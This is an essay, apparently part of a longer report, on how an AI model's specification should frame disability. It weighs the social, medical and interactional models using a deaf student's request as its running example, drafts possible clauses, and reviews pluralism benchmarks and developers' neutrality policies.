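The social model is about what causes disability, and it doesn't settle how bad it would be to be deaf in a society that captioned everything. In *The Minority Body* (2016), a book about physical disability, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view, that being disabled does not by itself make a life worse. The opposing bad-difference view is that disability does make a life worse, beyond the effects of stigma and social barriers.

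In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) complains that philosophers keep exaggerating the mere-difference view. She denies that having fewer abilities or options reliably lowers a person's wellbeing. Nobody assumes that Michael Phelps has a better life than other people because he can swim faster, or that Scrooge is better off than Bob Cratchit because his money gives him more choices. But she accepts that disability tends to make people's lives go worse in present conditions, since it is associated with poverty, unemployment and isolation, and that some of its disadvantages would remain in a just society. She has limited mobility herself, for example, and would be worse at running and lifting in any society.

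Barnes's main reason for taking the view seriously is that much of the disability rights movement describes disabled people's own experience this way. Majorities have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and these dismissals were often mistaken and seriously harmful. She accepts that activists can be wrong, but she thinks it takes very good reasons to conclude that they are systematically wrong about whether their lives are worse, and that it isn't enough for this to seem obvious to a non-disabled person.

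A developer could accept this argument without taking a side on how disability affects wellbeing. The model would only need to avoid consoling the student for being deaf, or assuming that they would rather be able to hear, when they asked only about lectures.

### Would it be permissible to cause disability?

Critics of the mere-difference view argue that if being disabled is no worse than not being disabled, then it should be permissible to make someone disabled. They say it obviously isn't, and conclude that disability must be bad.

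Barnes replies that there are other reasons not to cause a disability. In one of her cases, someone plays carelessly with a laser and blinds a colleague. Someone who holds the mere-difference view can condemn this because adjusting to blindness is hard, and because people shouldn't interfere drastically in someone else's life without justification, even if the person ends up no worse off. In her view, becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not. She adds that critics' examples often involve other harms. Kahane and Savulescu used the example of thalidomide, a drug that damaged babies' limbs when pregnant women took it. About 40 per cent of the affected babies died within a year, which people can call a tragedy whatever their view of disability.

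Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, agree about the laser but think two of Barnes's other cases cause more trouble. In Disabled Baby, Cara has her six-month-old daughter, Daisy, undergo a painless procedure that makes her permanently disabled, because Cara values disability and expects Daisy to be happy. In Reverse Disabled Baby, Daisy is disabled and Cara has her treated so that she grows up non-disabled. In both cases, Daisy is too young for the procedure to disrupt a settled life, and she won't remember it. Most people think Cara does wrong in Disabled Baby and does something good in Reverse Disabled Baby.

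A defender of the mere-difference view could say that making Daisy disabled is riskier. But Andrić and Wündisch ask where the extra risk comes from. If it comes from society's unjust treatment of disabled people, it would disappear in a just society, yet most people would presumably still judge the two cases differently there. If it doesn't come from injustice, then disability itself seems to put wellbeing at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the mere-difference view.

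Barnes answers that Cara acts wrongly in both cases, because in both she makes a drastic change to her child without justification. This is consistent, but few people would accept that the treatment is wrong. Barnes regards the intuition that it isn't wrong as weak evidence, because it seems to rest on the assumption that disability is bad, which many disabled people dispute. The objection therefore doesn't refute the mere-difference view, but anyone who feels sure that the treatment helps Daisy has a reason to doubt that view.

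The real request closest to Barnes's Reverse Disabled Baby case probably comes from hearing parents who ask an assistant whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. An assistant that applied her verdict on that case directly would discourage the implant. But Barnes says that other defenders of the mere-difference view need not share her verdict, and that money, access to health care and other practical circumstances matter in real decisions. She also sees nothing wrong with research into cures, since some disabled people want them and some probably still would in a fairer world. A specification that adopted the mere-difference view would therefore need separate guidance for these parents.

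*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of the bad-difference view is a milder claim, that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Barnes could accept much of this claim about the world as it is, and attribute much of the gap to how society treats disabled people. An assistant can therefore acknowledge that deaf students often have a harder time at university without taking sides on why.

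### A draft clause

The arguments so far support a fairly moderate clause, something like this:

> When a user describes a difficulty related to a disability, begin with what could change in their surroundings and who could change it. Do not assume that they want to be, or to appear, non-disabled. Give full and accurate information about treatment and devices if they ask for it, or if a delay could damage their health.

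A worked example in the specification would help. The compliant reply to the deaf student would explain how to get captions, offer to draft the email and ask whether the student also wants to hear about devices. The violating reply would start by suggesting a hearing test.

Supporters would probably want this as a user-level default and not a guideline, so that only an explicit request would change it. The clause sets the AI model's starting point without committing it to the claim that society alone causes disability, which makes the clause easier to defend than one that copied the social model.

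The clause would still fail in some cases. Suppose the student lost their hearing last week. Sudden hearing loss can be an emergency, and doctors advise starting steroid treatment within about two weeks. The clause has an exception for this, but it only works if the assistant finds out when the problem began. A student who says "I can't follow my lectures" hasn't said when it started, and an assistant that immediately suggested captions might never ask. The clause should probably require the assistant to check whether a difficulty is new or getting worse before it offers anything else.

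The clause would also put the less useful advice first for people whose main problem is pain, or who face barriers nobody can remove. And a model following it would have to guess who counts as having a disability. A seventy-year-old who can't hear the television may not think of themselves as disabled, and would be puzzled by advice on what the broadcaster owes them when a hearing aid would also help at meals and on phone calls.

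The social model also works best where someone has a duty to act and the means to do so. In some poor countries, people can need a physically fit body to earn a living and may have no agency to enforce a right to adjustments. A street trader there who has injured a leg and asks how to keep working needs to know about cheap treatment or a crutch, because a letter about accessibility would reach no one who could act on it.

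## The case for counting impairment itself as a harm

People who count impairment itself as a harm start from cases like constant pain, which would make someone worse off in any society, however well it treated them. They can accept that captions help deaf students and ramps help wheelchair users, but they deny that people's surroundings explain all the harm.

Accounts of this kind differ in how much weight they give the body. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines disease by biology alone. Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane ask whether a trait makes a person's life go worse. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare and the World Health Organization (WHO) support the interactional model, in which disability depends on both the body and the surroundings.

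### Disease as below-normal function

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to say what a disease is without relying on anyone's opinion about which conditions are desirable. His definition has four steps:

1. Choose a group of organisms with the same biological design. For people, this means one sex in one age group, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. Find out what each part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that group. This is the part's normal function.
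3. Someone is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below the typical level.

The deaf student's ears pick up much less speech than those of most people their age, so deafness is a disease by this definition, and it would still be one if every lecture had captions. Boorse holds that people with diabetes have a disease even while daily insulin controls it, and by the same reasoning the student would still have one while using a hearing aid. He used "disease" much more broadly than most people do, and Boorse (2024) recalls that he later replaced the term with "pathological condition".

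The definition can separate cases that the idea of disadvantage can't. Being short may disadvantage someone more than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Colour blindness is a disease, while being unable to see in the dark as cats do isn't, because human eyes typically can't.

Counting impairment itself as a harm also means that bodily damage still matters when a person's surroundings suit it. The physician J. A. Ryle had claimed that a small, stocky coal miner from Durham, whose build partly reflected a malnourished childhood, was probably better adapted to underground work than a robust police recruit. Boorse answered that a condition can help someone at work and still be a disease, and that the opposite principle would make bad labour law. Suppose a foundry worker tells an assistant that most of the crew have lost some hearing, but that it causes no trouble because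 everyone has learned to shout and point. An assistant that looked only for barriers would find none, but the worker should still be warned that the noise could be damaging their ears.

However, Boorse doesn't claim that every disease harms the person who has it. Cowpox could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a conscript out of the infantry. He also doesn't think that a disease always needs treatment. The medical model goes further on both points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, its adherents hold that impaired function makes disabled people worse off and explains most of their disadvantage. A specification writer who accepted Boorse's biology would still need a reason to think deafness was bad for the student.

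### Amundson's objection to "normal"

The philosopher of biology Ron Amundson attacked the idea of normal function in *Against Normal Function* (2000). He argued that biology doesn't support a sharp division between normal and abnormal people, because bodies vary and adapt as they develop. One of his examples is a goat born without usable front legs. It learned to move on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles developed to suit. He also distinguished how well someone does something from how they do it. A wheelchair user may cover a kilometre faster than someone on foot, and signers can converse as quickly as speakers. In his view, people mistake an unusual way of doing things for a defect, and blame biology for disadvantages that come from surroundings designed for the usual way.

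Boorse had answered part of this in advance. He pointed out that human bodies are similar enough for doctors to rely on a patient's pancreas being near the stomach and secreting particular enzymes. He also allowed for harmless variety, such as blood groups, several of which are equally normal.

Amundson is more convincing about what a departure from the average means for someone's life. Boorse's definition tests each part of the body separately, so a deaf person who signs with family, friends and colleagues counts as having the same disease as one who can't talk to anyone. If a model's only information were that their ears worked below the typical level, it couldn't identify which of them needed help.

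Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't show that health is free of value judgements either, because biology alone doesn't settle which comparison group is right. Boorse compares people with others of the same age and sex. If he compared the student with other deaf people, the student's ears would be typical. Boorse himself accepts that the exact point at which low function becomes disease is a convention.

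The measurement is still valid despite these objections. An assistant can tell the student that their hearing is well below average for their age without suggesting that being average is valuable in itself. This information may help the student choose a device.

### Harm as lost wellbeing

Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, define disability without reference to normality. In their welfarist account, a disability is a stable physical or psychological feature of a person that significantly reduces that person's wellbeing in given circumstances, excluding any reduction caused by prejudice. They mean this to revise the everyday use of the word, and some of the results are odd. On their account, asthma and short sight are mild disabilities, and everyone has some disability. Poor impulse control could be a greater disability than a missing arm. A patient whose IQ fell from 160 to 140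 after heart surgery might have acquired a small disability while staying in the top 2 per cent of the population.

The same feature can be a disability for one person and not for another. Savulescu and Kahane think deafness usually reduces wellbeing in the world as it is, because it cuts people off from music and voices and makes alarms easy to miss. But it might be an advantage in a library, and might matter very little to someone who lives in a well-resourced deaf community. They say hearing would be the disability for some deaf adults whose plans are closely tied to being deaf and who would find becoming able to hear painful and difficult.

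This avoids much of Amundson's objection, since nobody has to compare the student with an average person. It also lets people investigate part of the dispute with Elizabeth Barnes's mere-difference view, namely how much a particular impairment lowers wellbeing when others behave decently.

Savulescu and Kahane warn against answering such questions by reflection alone, and one of their own rough answers shows the risk. They doubt that achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, does much to reduce a person's quality of life, prejudice aside. But Shakespeare, who has achondroplasia, has written about spinal problems for which he turns to orthopaedics and physiotherapy, so even Savulescu and Kahane, who believe that bodies can cause harm, may have underestimated how much this condition causes.

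The clause about prejudice is also hard to apply. If a university designed its lectures for hearing students without meaning any harm, the missing captions count among the circumstances in which deafness reduces a student's wellbeing. But the clause excludes the same loss if a lecturer switches the captions off out of contempt for deaf people. The student misses the same words in both cases, and an assistant will rarely know the motive.

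The distinction does have one practical use. Savulescu and Kahane agree with the social model's supporters that if prejudice causes a harm, there is a presumption in favour of removing the prejudice rather than changing the person's body. For other harms, they think the choice between changing the person and changing the surroundings depends on cost, safety, ease and justice.

*Disability as Inability* criticises the wellbeing theory and treats disabilities as particular kinds of inability. This approach is attractive partly because a paralysed person with a very happy life still can't climb stairs and needs a lift. Another difficulty for the wellbeing theory is that it counts everyone as disabled, so it can't help an official decide who should get a disability benefit.

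Neither problem matters much to an assistant, because it seldom has to decide whether someone is disabled. It can ask how a condition affects the person's life in their circumstances without using the word "disabled". That would suit the seventy-year-old who can't hear the television but doesn't think of themselves as disabled.

### Body and surroundings together

Shakespeare (2004), in *Social models of disability and other life strategies*, criticised what he called the "strong" social model, the British version that began with UPIAS. He admired much of it, because it had helped disabled people feel angry at discrimination instead of ashamed of themselves and had given them a list of barriers to remove. But he believed that most impairments were real, that many were pathological, and that it made sense to prevent them or look for cures. He did not think impairment made life not worth living,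 or even that it was a bigger problem than society. Shakespeare and Watson (2001), in *The social model of disability*, had already argued that it was time to move beyond the model.

Shakespeare argued that no society could remove every barrier, because people's needs conflict. A dropped kerb helps a wheelchair user but can be dangerous for a blind pedestrian. A typeface that works for partially sighted readers may not work for people with dyslexia. Finding out which arrangement suits someone requires asking about their impairment. He concluded that different problems need different remedies. He needed physiotherapy for his spine, but he had to negotiate over an inaccessible workplace and campaign about bad transport.

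In *Disability*, Thomas replied to a later book by Shakespeare, arguing that he had unfairly presented British disability studies as unable to analyse the effects of impairment. Thomas may be right about the academic field, but a specification writer is more likely to borrow a one-sentence statement of the social model than the field's best work on impairment.

WHO's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (2001) is an official version of the interactional model and describes itself as an integration of the medical and social models. It is a system for recording how someone is doing, with six components.

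| Component | Meaning | The deaf student |
|---|---|---|
| Health condition | A disease, disorder or injury | Damage to the inner ear |
| Body functions and structures | How the body works and is built; a problem here is an impairment | Reduced hearing |
| Activities | Carrying out tasks | Difficulty following speech |
| Participation | Involvement in life situations | Left out of class discussion |
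| Environmental factors | Physical and social surroundings, including attitudes, which can help or hinder | No captions, but a classmate who shares notes |
| Personal factors | Age, education, habits, ways of coping and so on | Lip-reads well, doesn't sign |

"Disability" in this system covers impairments, difficulties with activities and restrictions on participation. Each can affect the others. For example, unused limbs lose muscle, and people who live in institutions can lose social skills.

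Recording the components separately discourages people from guessing one from another. CDC's *The ICF* (2024), the American public health agency's overview of the classification, describes two men with spinal cord injuries who both have difficulty walking. One has trouble working and using public transport because buildings and vehicles are inaccessible. The other takes part in work, sport and leisure without problems, helped by his education, equipment, accessible buildings and family. A person can also face restrictions without any impairment. For example, stigma can keep someone with HIV but no symptoms out of a job.

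WHO distinguishes capacity, which is what a person can do in a standard environment such as a test room, from performance, which is what they do in their usual environment. It treats the gap between them as a guide to what could change in the surroundings. If the student follows speech well in a quiet test room but badly in an echoing lecture hall, the gap suggests that the hall is a problem. But if neither room has captions and the student follows very little in either, there is no gap, even though captions would help in both. An assistant would do better to ask the student what would help than to rely on the gap.

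### Does the social model deny that impairment matters?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2023 that the social model, in its advocates' own words, does deny this. He quoted Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS as saying there was "no causal connection" between impairment and disability. He also quoted the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that medical care "should not focus on cures or treatments" meant to remove impairments.

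Alexander replied that a blind person alone on a desert island is worse off than a sighted one, even though no society is there to oppress either. His grandmother, who was blind for the last thirty years of her life, had free audiobooks from the Library of Congress but still wished she could see. He preferred an interactional view, and called the medical model a bogeyman that nobody admits to believing.

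One could object that bad bus services strand blind people, not their inability to drive. Alexander answered that failing to solve a problem isn't the same as causing it, just as the police don't cause an assault by failing to station an officer nearby. His answer is weaker than it sounds, because people judge what caused something partly by what they consider normal. If a council cancelled a bus that its town had always had, most people would say the council had stranded the blind people who rode it.

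In a LessWrong reply, *Contra Contra the Social Model of Disability*, DirectedEvolution accused Alexander of attacking a straw man or a weak version of the social model. DirectedEvolution described the social model as close to an interactional view with a moral demand added, and said that some people do believe the medical model. In a second Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander answered that he had taken account of the special meaning of "disability", and that impairments can be bad apart from any social response. He thought that redefining a familiar word let advocates keep its emotional force while changing what people were allowed to feel bad about.

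UPIAS defined disability as something society causes, so by that definition the islander has an impairment but no disability. The example is consistent with the definition, but it shows that ending disability in this sense would leave some of the harm in place.

The San Francisco statement is different because it recommends a kind of care, which no definition can justify. Following it literally would leave people blind from cataracts that a surgeon could remove in ten minutes. Alexander is right to reject it, and right that strong wording isn't confined to careless web pages. In *Understanding the Social Model of Disability*, a defence of the model, the sociologist Colin Barnes (2019) wrote that people with recognised impairments are "disabled by an unjust and uncaring society".

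But Alexander goes too far when he attributes a ban on cures to the social model in general. Oliver, who named it, wanted doctors to treat illness in disabled people. DirectedEvolution is also right that the medical model has adherents. The schools that banned signing acted on something like it. Philosophers have since defended it by name, as the view that a disability is a lasting biological dysfunction that significantly impairs a person. That version is compatible with spending heavily on accommodations, so it differs from the caricature of the medical model.

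Some of Alexander's readers defended the social model as a political tool, whether or not it was true. One of them, Allan Smith, has a condition that can suddenly leave him unable to walk or to recognise a car. He wrote that society could do very little about this and that blaming society did nothing for him, but he valued the model as a no-compromise position that forces people to rethink policies. An assistant can reasonably take such a position when a student asks it to draft a letter demanding captions, but not when someone asks what is wrong and what would help.

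### Pain and cataracts

Suppose a user writes that their back has hurt every day for two years and that they are falling behind at work. A reply that opened by explaining how workplaces disable people would sound dismissive, and it would probably be wrong about most of the loss, as in the earlier example where adjustments recovered only a quarter of it. The assistant should start with the pain. It could ask what the user has tried, check for signs of an emergency such as new numbness or weakness in the legs, and explain which treatments have good evidence. It should also suggest flexible hours and a better chair in the same reply, because the user can ask for them while waiting for an appointment.

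The interactional model can fail this person too. WHO calls its approach "biopsychosocial". Another of Alexander's readers, Michelle Taylor, reported that the word has a bad reputation among disability activists. According to Taylor, people have cited it to replace painkillers with cognitive behaviour therapy, and British officials have used it to refuse benefits on the grounds that claimants could overcome their impairments. One reader's account doesn't show how often this happens, but an AI model could easily make the same mistake by going from the fact that psychology affects pain to suggesting that the user think more positively. A specification should let the model describe psychological treatment as an option, with the evidence for it, but forbid any hint that the pain is imaginary or due to a lack of effort.

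Cataracts expose a gap in the draft clause on disability, which required the model to describe treatment only if the user asked or if delay could damage their health. Imagine someone whose sight has slowly turned cloudy and who wants help persuading their employer to provide large-print documents. They haven't asked about treatment, and a few months' delay may do no lasting damage. A model could follow the clause exactly and never mention that the cause might be a cataract, which a short operation can usually fix. The clause needs an addition:

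> If there may be an effective treatment that the user does not know about, mention it briefly, even if they asked only about their surroundings. Do not raise it again if they are not interested.

The condition about what the user knows is meant for people like a Deaf adult who has signed since childhood and has heard about cochlear implants many times. If they ask for help finding an interpreter, the assistant should simply help them find one.

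### Which factor to change first

The interactional model may seem the obvious choice for a developer who wants to adopt one framing. Begon, for example, rejects strict versions of both the medical and social models and favours a hybrid, arguing that social change alone couldn't eliminate disability.

Critics object that the interactional model still begins with the individual. WHO's classification partly supports them. Its diagram has a health condition at the top. The classification defines impairments as deviations from population standards, and leaves the judgement mainly to people qualified to assess bodies and minds. It also compares what someone does with what people without the condition do. An assistant that worked through these components in order would ask for a diagnosis before asking about the lecture. This is fairly easy to fix, because the idea of interaction doesn't require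 that order. The assistant could start by asking what happens in the lecture and work back from there.

The interactional model doesn't specify what to change, and this problem is harder to fix. WHO says only that a change to one component may alter others, and Savulescu and Kahane list cost, safety, ease and justice without ranking them. Two developers could both write the interactional model into their specifications, and one assistant could suggest an audiologist first while the other suggested captions.

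A specification would have to set its own order. It could put anything urgent first, then whatever is likely to help this person most by the time they need it. That would settle the cases of back pain and cataracts, but not always the student's, because a good hearing device and good captions might help about equally. The choice would then depend on things the student knows and the assistant doesn't, such as how tiring they find listening all day.

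## The case for presenting several framings

When the better choice depends on things only the student knows, an assistant can present the options and let the student choose. Supporters of presenting several framings would make this the general rule wherever informed people disagree about values.

Facts alone can't settle whether deafness is bad for someone, or who should pay for captions. A developer's staff have no special expertise on those questions, nobody appointed them to decide for everyone else, and it is the student who has to live with the result. A student who reads about only one option may never learn of the other, and presenting both still lets them pick the one the developer would have put first.

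Given this last point, presenting several framings seems the cautious choice for a developer unsure which is right, provided that reading about the alternatives is little burden to the student and that a model can describe each one fairly.

### OpenAI's objectivity default

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a default headed "Assume an objective point of view". On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. It should give more attention to views that more people accept and that the evidence supports better.

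Presenting several framings is one of the defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 revision kept this default, and that the model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear. By that standard, a student who writes "my hearing problem" has not asked for the medical framing.

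OpenAI's stated reason for its objectivity default is that an assistant's goal should be to "assist humanity, not to shape it", and it regards forming opinions as a core part of a person's autonomy. OpenAI also says that if its models followed their own view of what is good for society instead of following instructions, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It makes that argument for the chain of command, not the objectivity default, but the same worry applies to a company that picks one account of disability for hundreds of millions of users.

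In one of OpenAI's worked examples, which resembles the student's request, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The compliant reply gives the advantages and drawbacks of each, suggests whom each might suit and offers more information on either. The violating reply recommends adoption on ethical grounds, and OpenAI objects that its moralistic tone might alienate people who have valid reasons for considering a breeder. An assistant could likewise compare captions and hearing devices without recommending one. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition also says the model should address the possible readings of an ambiguous question if it can.

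OpenAI still makes some moral judgements under this default. The model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes. Presumably it should do the same if someone asks whether deaf people should be allowed to go to university. But a supporter of the social model could say that a university without captions is already keeping deaf people out, so captions are part of the same question. Someone at the developer has to decide which parts of that question are settled.

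The instruction on dividing attention is also hard to apply. Most people can hear and probably think of deafness as a medical problem, so dividing space by how widely each framing is accepted would give the medical one most of it. Evidence doesn't help much, because a trial can show how well an implant works but not whether a deaf person ought to want one. OpenAI accepts that the Model Spec is underspecified. In 2025 it asked members of the public to rank four answers to a prompt and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec. It warned that the result would therefore depend partly on which model did the ranking.

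### Measuring how much of the range an answer covers

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a more formal version of this idea, called Overton pluralism, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model includes all the reasonable answers to a question in a single reply. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

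To measure this, researchers need a reference set, which is a list of the views that people actually support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) then defines two quantities:

- Coverage is the number of supported views in the answer, divided by the number of supported views in the reference set.
- Validity is the number of supported views in the answer, divided by the number of all views in the answer.

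Suppose five views about curing deafness have real support. An answer that gives three of them has a coverage of 3/5 and a validity of 3/3. If the model adds one more supported view and two that hardly anyone would defend, coverage rises to 4/5 but validity falls to 4/6. A developer that measured only coverage would prefer the longer answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark of coverage called Overton-Bench. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it to test models trained to give a wider range of views, describes the procedure:

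1. The benchmark supplies 60 questions, with opinions that people wrote in their own words, and sorts those people into groups with similar opinions on each question.
2. The model under test answers each question once.
3. A second model, acting as judge, predicts on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the answer would represent each person.
4. The benchmark averages these ratings within each opinion group and combines the results into a score.

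The score reflects how many of the groups an answer represents well, with 1 meaning all of them. In 2025 Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported average scores of 0.35 to 0.41 for eight models. Developers have since replaced those models, but the scores suggest that an answer written without special instructions can leave out most of the groups.

The score also depends on whose opinions went into the reference set. A random sample of a thousand Americans would include very few who grew up signing, and they might not form a separate group. An answer could then get a perfect score without mentioning the view that deafness needs no cure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the reference set vary between groups of people, which would at least make the dependence visible.

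*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, PluralEval, that uses crowd discussions instead. It extracts individual opinions from a discussion, clusters them, and has a model judge which clusters an answer expresses. For deafness, a forum for parents of deaf babies and a forum for sign language users could produce completely different results.

Covering many views is different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that coverage had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, possibly because a careful middle position represents nobody very well. The sentence "Deafness can bring challenges, and people's choices deserve respect" would offend few readers, but neither a Deaf signer nor a surgeon would recognise their own view in it.

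A model also can't present a view that it won't or can't argue for. In *POW* (2025), Azzopardi and Moshfeghi mapped the political positions that models would defend. Most of the models would not or could not argue for left or right authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. A developer might defend the first gap as deliberate caution, but the lack of libertarian arguments is harder to excuse. It matters here because a user who wonders whether a university should have to pay for captions might never see a good version of the libertarian answer. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would defend did grow over successive versions, to as much as half of the political space.

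### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests something closer to fairness between users. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing sides, for example with one request about Democratic healthcare policies and another about Republican ones. Some requests ask for a persuasive essay, others for an analysis, a story or a joke.

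A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the two replies. To count as even-handed, they had to be similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The conditions also differed, since the Claude models had standing instructions that included being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

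Anthropic separately measured how often a reply acknowledged the other side. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at only 46 per cent. A model can therefore score very well on even-handedness by writing two equally good one-sided essays. If Anthropic added a pair of requests about cochlear implants for deaf babies, one for and one against, the result would show whether both users got equal help, but it would reveal little about what a model tells a parent who hasn't taken a side.

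Using an Anthropic model to grade Anthropic models is an obvious weakness. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and its grades for even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where the two models disagreed because GPT-5 accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a disability advocate asked for an argument against implants and got a balanced overview, while someone else got a rousing argument in favour, the advocate would have good reason to side with Sonnet 4.5's stricter grading.

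### An answer to "Is deafness something to be cured?"

An assistant that presents several framings might answer this question as follows:

> People disagree about this, and the answer depends partly on the person. Many people who lose their hearing as adults want it back, and many doctors regard deafness as a condition to treat. Hearing aids and cochlear implants help a lot of people follow speech, though they don't give typical hearing and results vary. Many Deaf people who sign see themselves as a community with its own language and culture. They don't feel anything is missing, and some worry that the search for a cure threatens that community. Others think the main problem is that schools, employers and public services shut deaf people out, and that captions and interpreters would help more people sooner than a cure. Are you asking about yourself, about a child, or out of general interest?

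It is less balanced than it looks. The medical framing comes first, gets 43 words against 35 for the cultural one and 30 for the social one, and is the only one with any evidence attached. The verbs differ too. Doctors "regard deafness as a condition", which is a view about deafness, while Deaf people "see themselves as a community", which sounds like a view about their own feelings. A better version of the third paragraph would begin with the fact that sign languages are full languages with their own grammar, and that many Deaf people who use one belong to a community with its own culture.

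The assistant could randomize the order of the framings so that, on average across many conversations, no framing would come first more often than the others. But each reader would still see only one order, and someone who stopped after the second paragraph would miss the rest.

The answer also assigns each view to a type of person. Many people who were born deaf both have an implant and sign, and none of the paragraphs describes them. Overton-Bench would penalise this if its sample included such people, because it measures how well an answer represents a person, not just whether it mentions an opinion.

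The most serious omission is the fact that deaf babies need full access to a language early, spoken or signed, and can have lasting difficulties with language if they don't get it. A hearing parent needs to know this more urgently than any of the three views, and people on every side of the argument could accept it. The question at the end might lead to it, but only if the parent replies.

### False balance

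False balance means presenting a weak position as though it were as strong as its rival. For years, some newspapers did this with climate change by quoting a sceptic alongside a scientist. An assistant told to present several framings could make the same mistake by giving a paragraph to a supplement sold as a cure for inherited deafness.

The usual reply is that a model should present several views on values and give one answer on facts. OpenAI follows this approach in its rule that the model should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective. The definition of validity above would also exclude the supplement, provided that the people who compile the reference set leave it out. The rule also works for sudden hearing loss, where the model should first advise the person to see a doctor, whatever they think about deaf culture.

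False balance about values is harder to handle, because people disagree about which moral views are reasonable. Some Deaf activists have described giving deaf babies cochlear implants as an attack on their culture, while some ethicists have argued that refusing an implant can amount to neglect. Each side might want the model to reject the other's position outright, as it would reject a defence of slavery. A developer that includes both positions would then be overruling both sides about whether the opposing view is reasonable.

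Supporters can answer that calling a question open is a smaller judgement than answering it, and that a mistake does less damage when the opposing argument is presented alongside it. They are usually right, but including a view can also do harm. A deaf woman who asks about pregnancy should not have to read, for the sake of balance, that some people think she shouldn't have children. A specification would need to exclude such views by name, so its writers would again rely on their own moral judgement.

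### A lecture tomorrow morning

Most people who mention a disability to an assistant want something done. A deaf student with a lecture in the morning doesn't need three theories of deafness. OpenAI addresses a similar problem in its example of a user who asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. It treats a warm yes as compliant, and a reply that adds a call for critical reflection on the nation's history as a violation.

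The assistant can avoid this by presenting options without the theories behind them:

> For tomorrow, you could try a live-caption app on your phone. For the rest of term, you could ask the university for captions or an interpreter, look into a hearing device or a microphone that the lecturer wears, or do both. Shall I draft an email to the university, or compare devices?

This takes 52 words and leaves both routes open. But it loses part of the social framing, in which the university owes the student captions, by saying only that the student "could ask" for them. If the law where the student lives requires captions, the assistant should say so, because that is a fact and it strengthens the student's position.

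Reading several framings is more of a burden for people who ask often, such as a Deaf professional who already knows about implants. Users can tell the model to stop repeating the framings, and sometimes the task itself contains that instruction. OpenAI wants its models to argue one side when a user asks, for example that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. Asking for a letter that demands captions is the same kind of request.

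### Whether any wording is neutral

A critic can still object that the assistant has to call the student's situation something. "Hearing loss" is wrong for someone who was born deaf and lost nothing. "Deaf", with a capital, implies a culture that the seventy-year-old who can't hear the television doesn't share. Even saying "people disagree about this" takes a position, since few people would want an assistant to begin that way when asked whether left-handedness needed a cure.

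Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, accepts much of this. He thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent to be useful and points out that people can deceive using only true facts. He proposes a test called maximum equal approval, under which an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves.

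This lets a developer compare two wordings without first finding a neutral one. The developer could show both versions of the paragraph about Deaf people to signers and to audiologists, and keep the one that does better with both. But the equality condition gives odd results if it is applied strictly. If 90 per cent of audiologists and 60 per cent of signers approved of one answer, and 55 per cent of each approved of another, the first would fail and the second would pass, although both groups preferred the first. Tolerating a modest gap would be more sensible.

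The test also requires someone to decide what the sides are and who belongs to them, which is difficult when many deaf people both sign and use implants. Nor can it remove every slanted word. Anthropic aims for Claude to use neutral terms "where possible" and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. An assistant can do the second by using each framing's own vocabulary, with "hearing loss" in the paragraph on treatment and "Deaf" in the paragraph on culture. It still needs words for the opening and closing lines, where the user's own word is often the simplest choice.

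## The case for following the user's framing

An assistant that follows the rule *defer to the user* adopts the user's vocabulary and their account of what the problem is.

The main argument for following the user's framing is that people know their own lives. The student knows how tiring lip-reading is, whether they have tried hearing aids, and whether the university's disability office answers email. An audiologist who disagreed with the student would at least have examined them, while an assistant has only a few typed sentences to go on.

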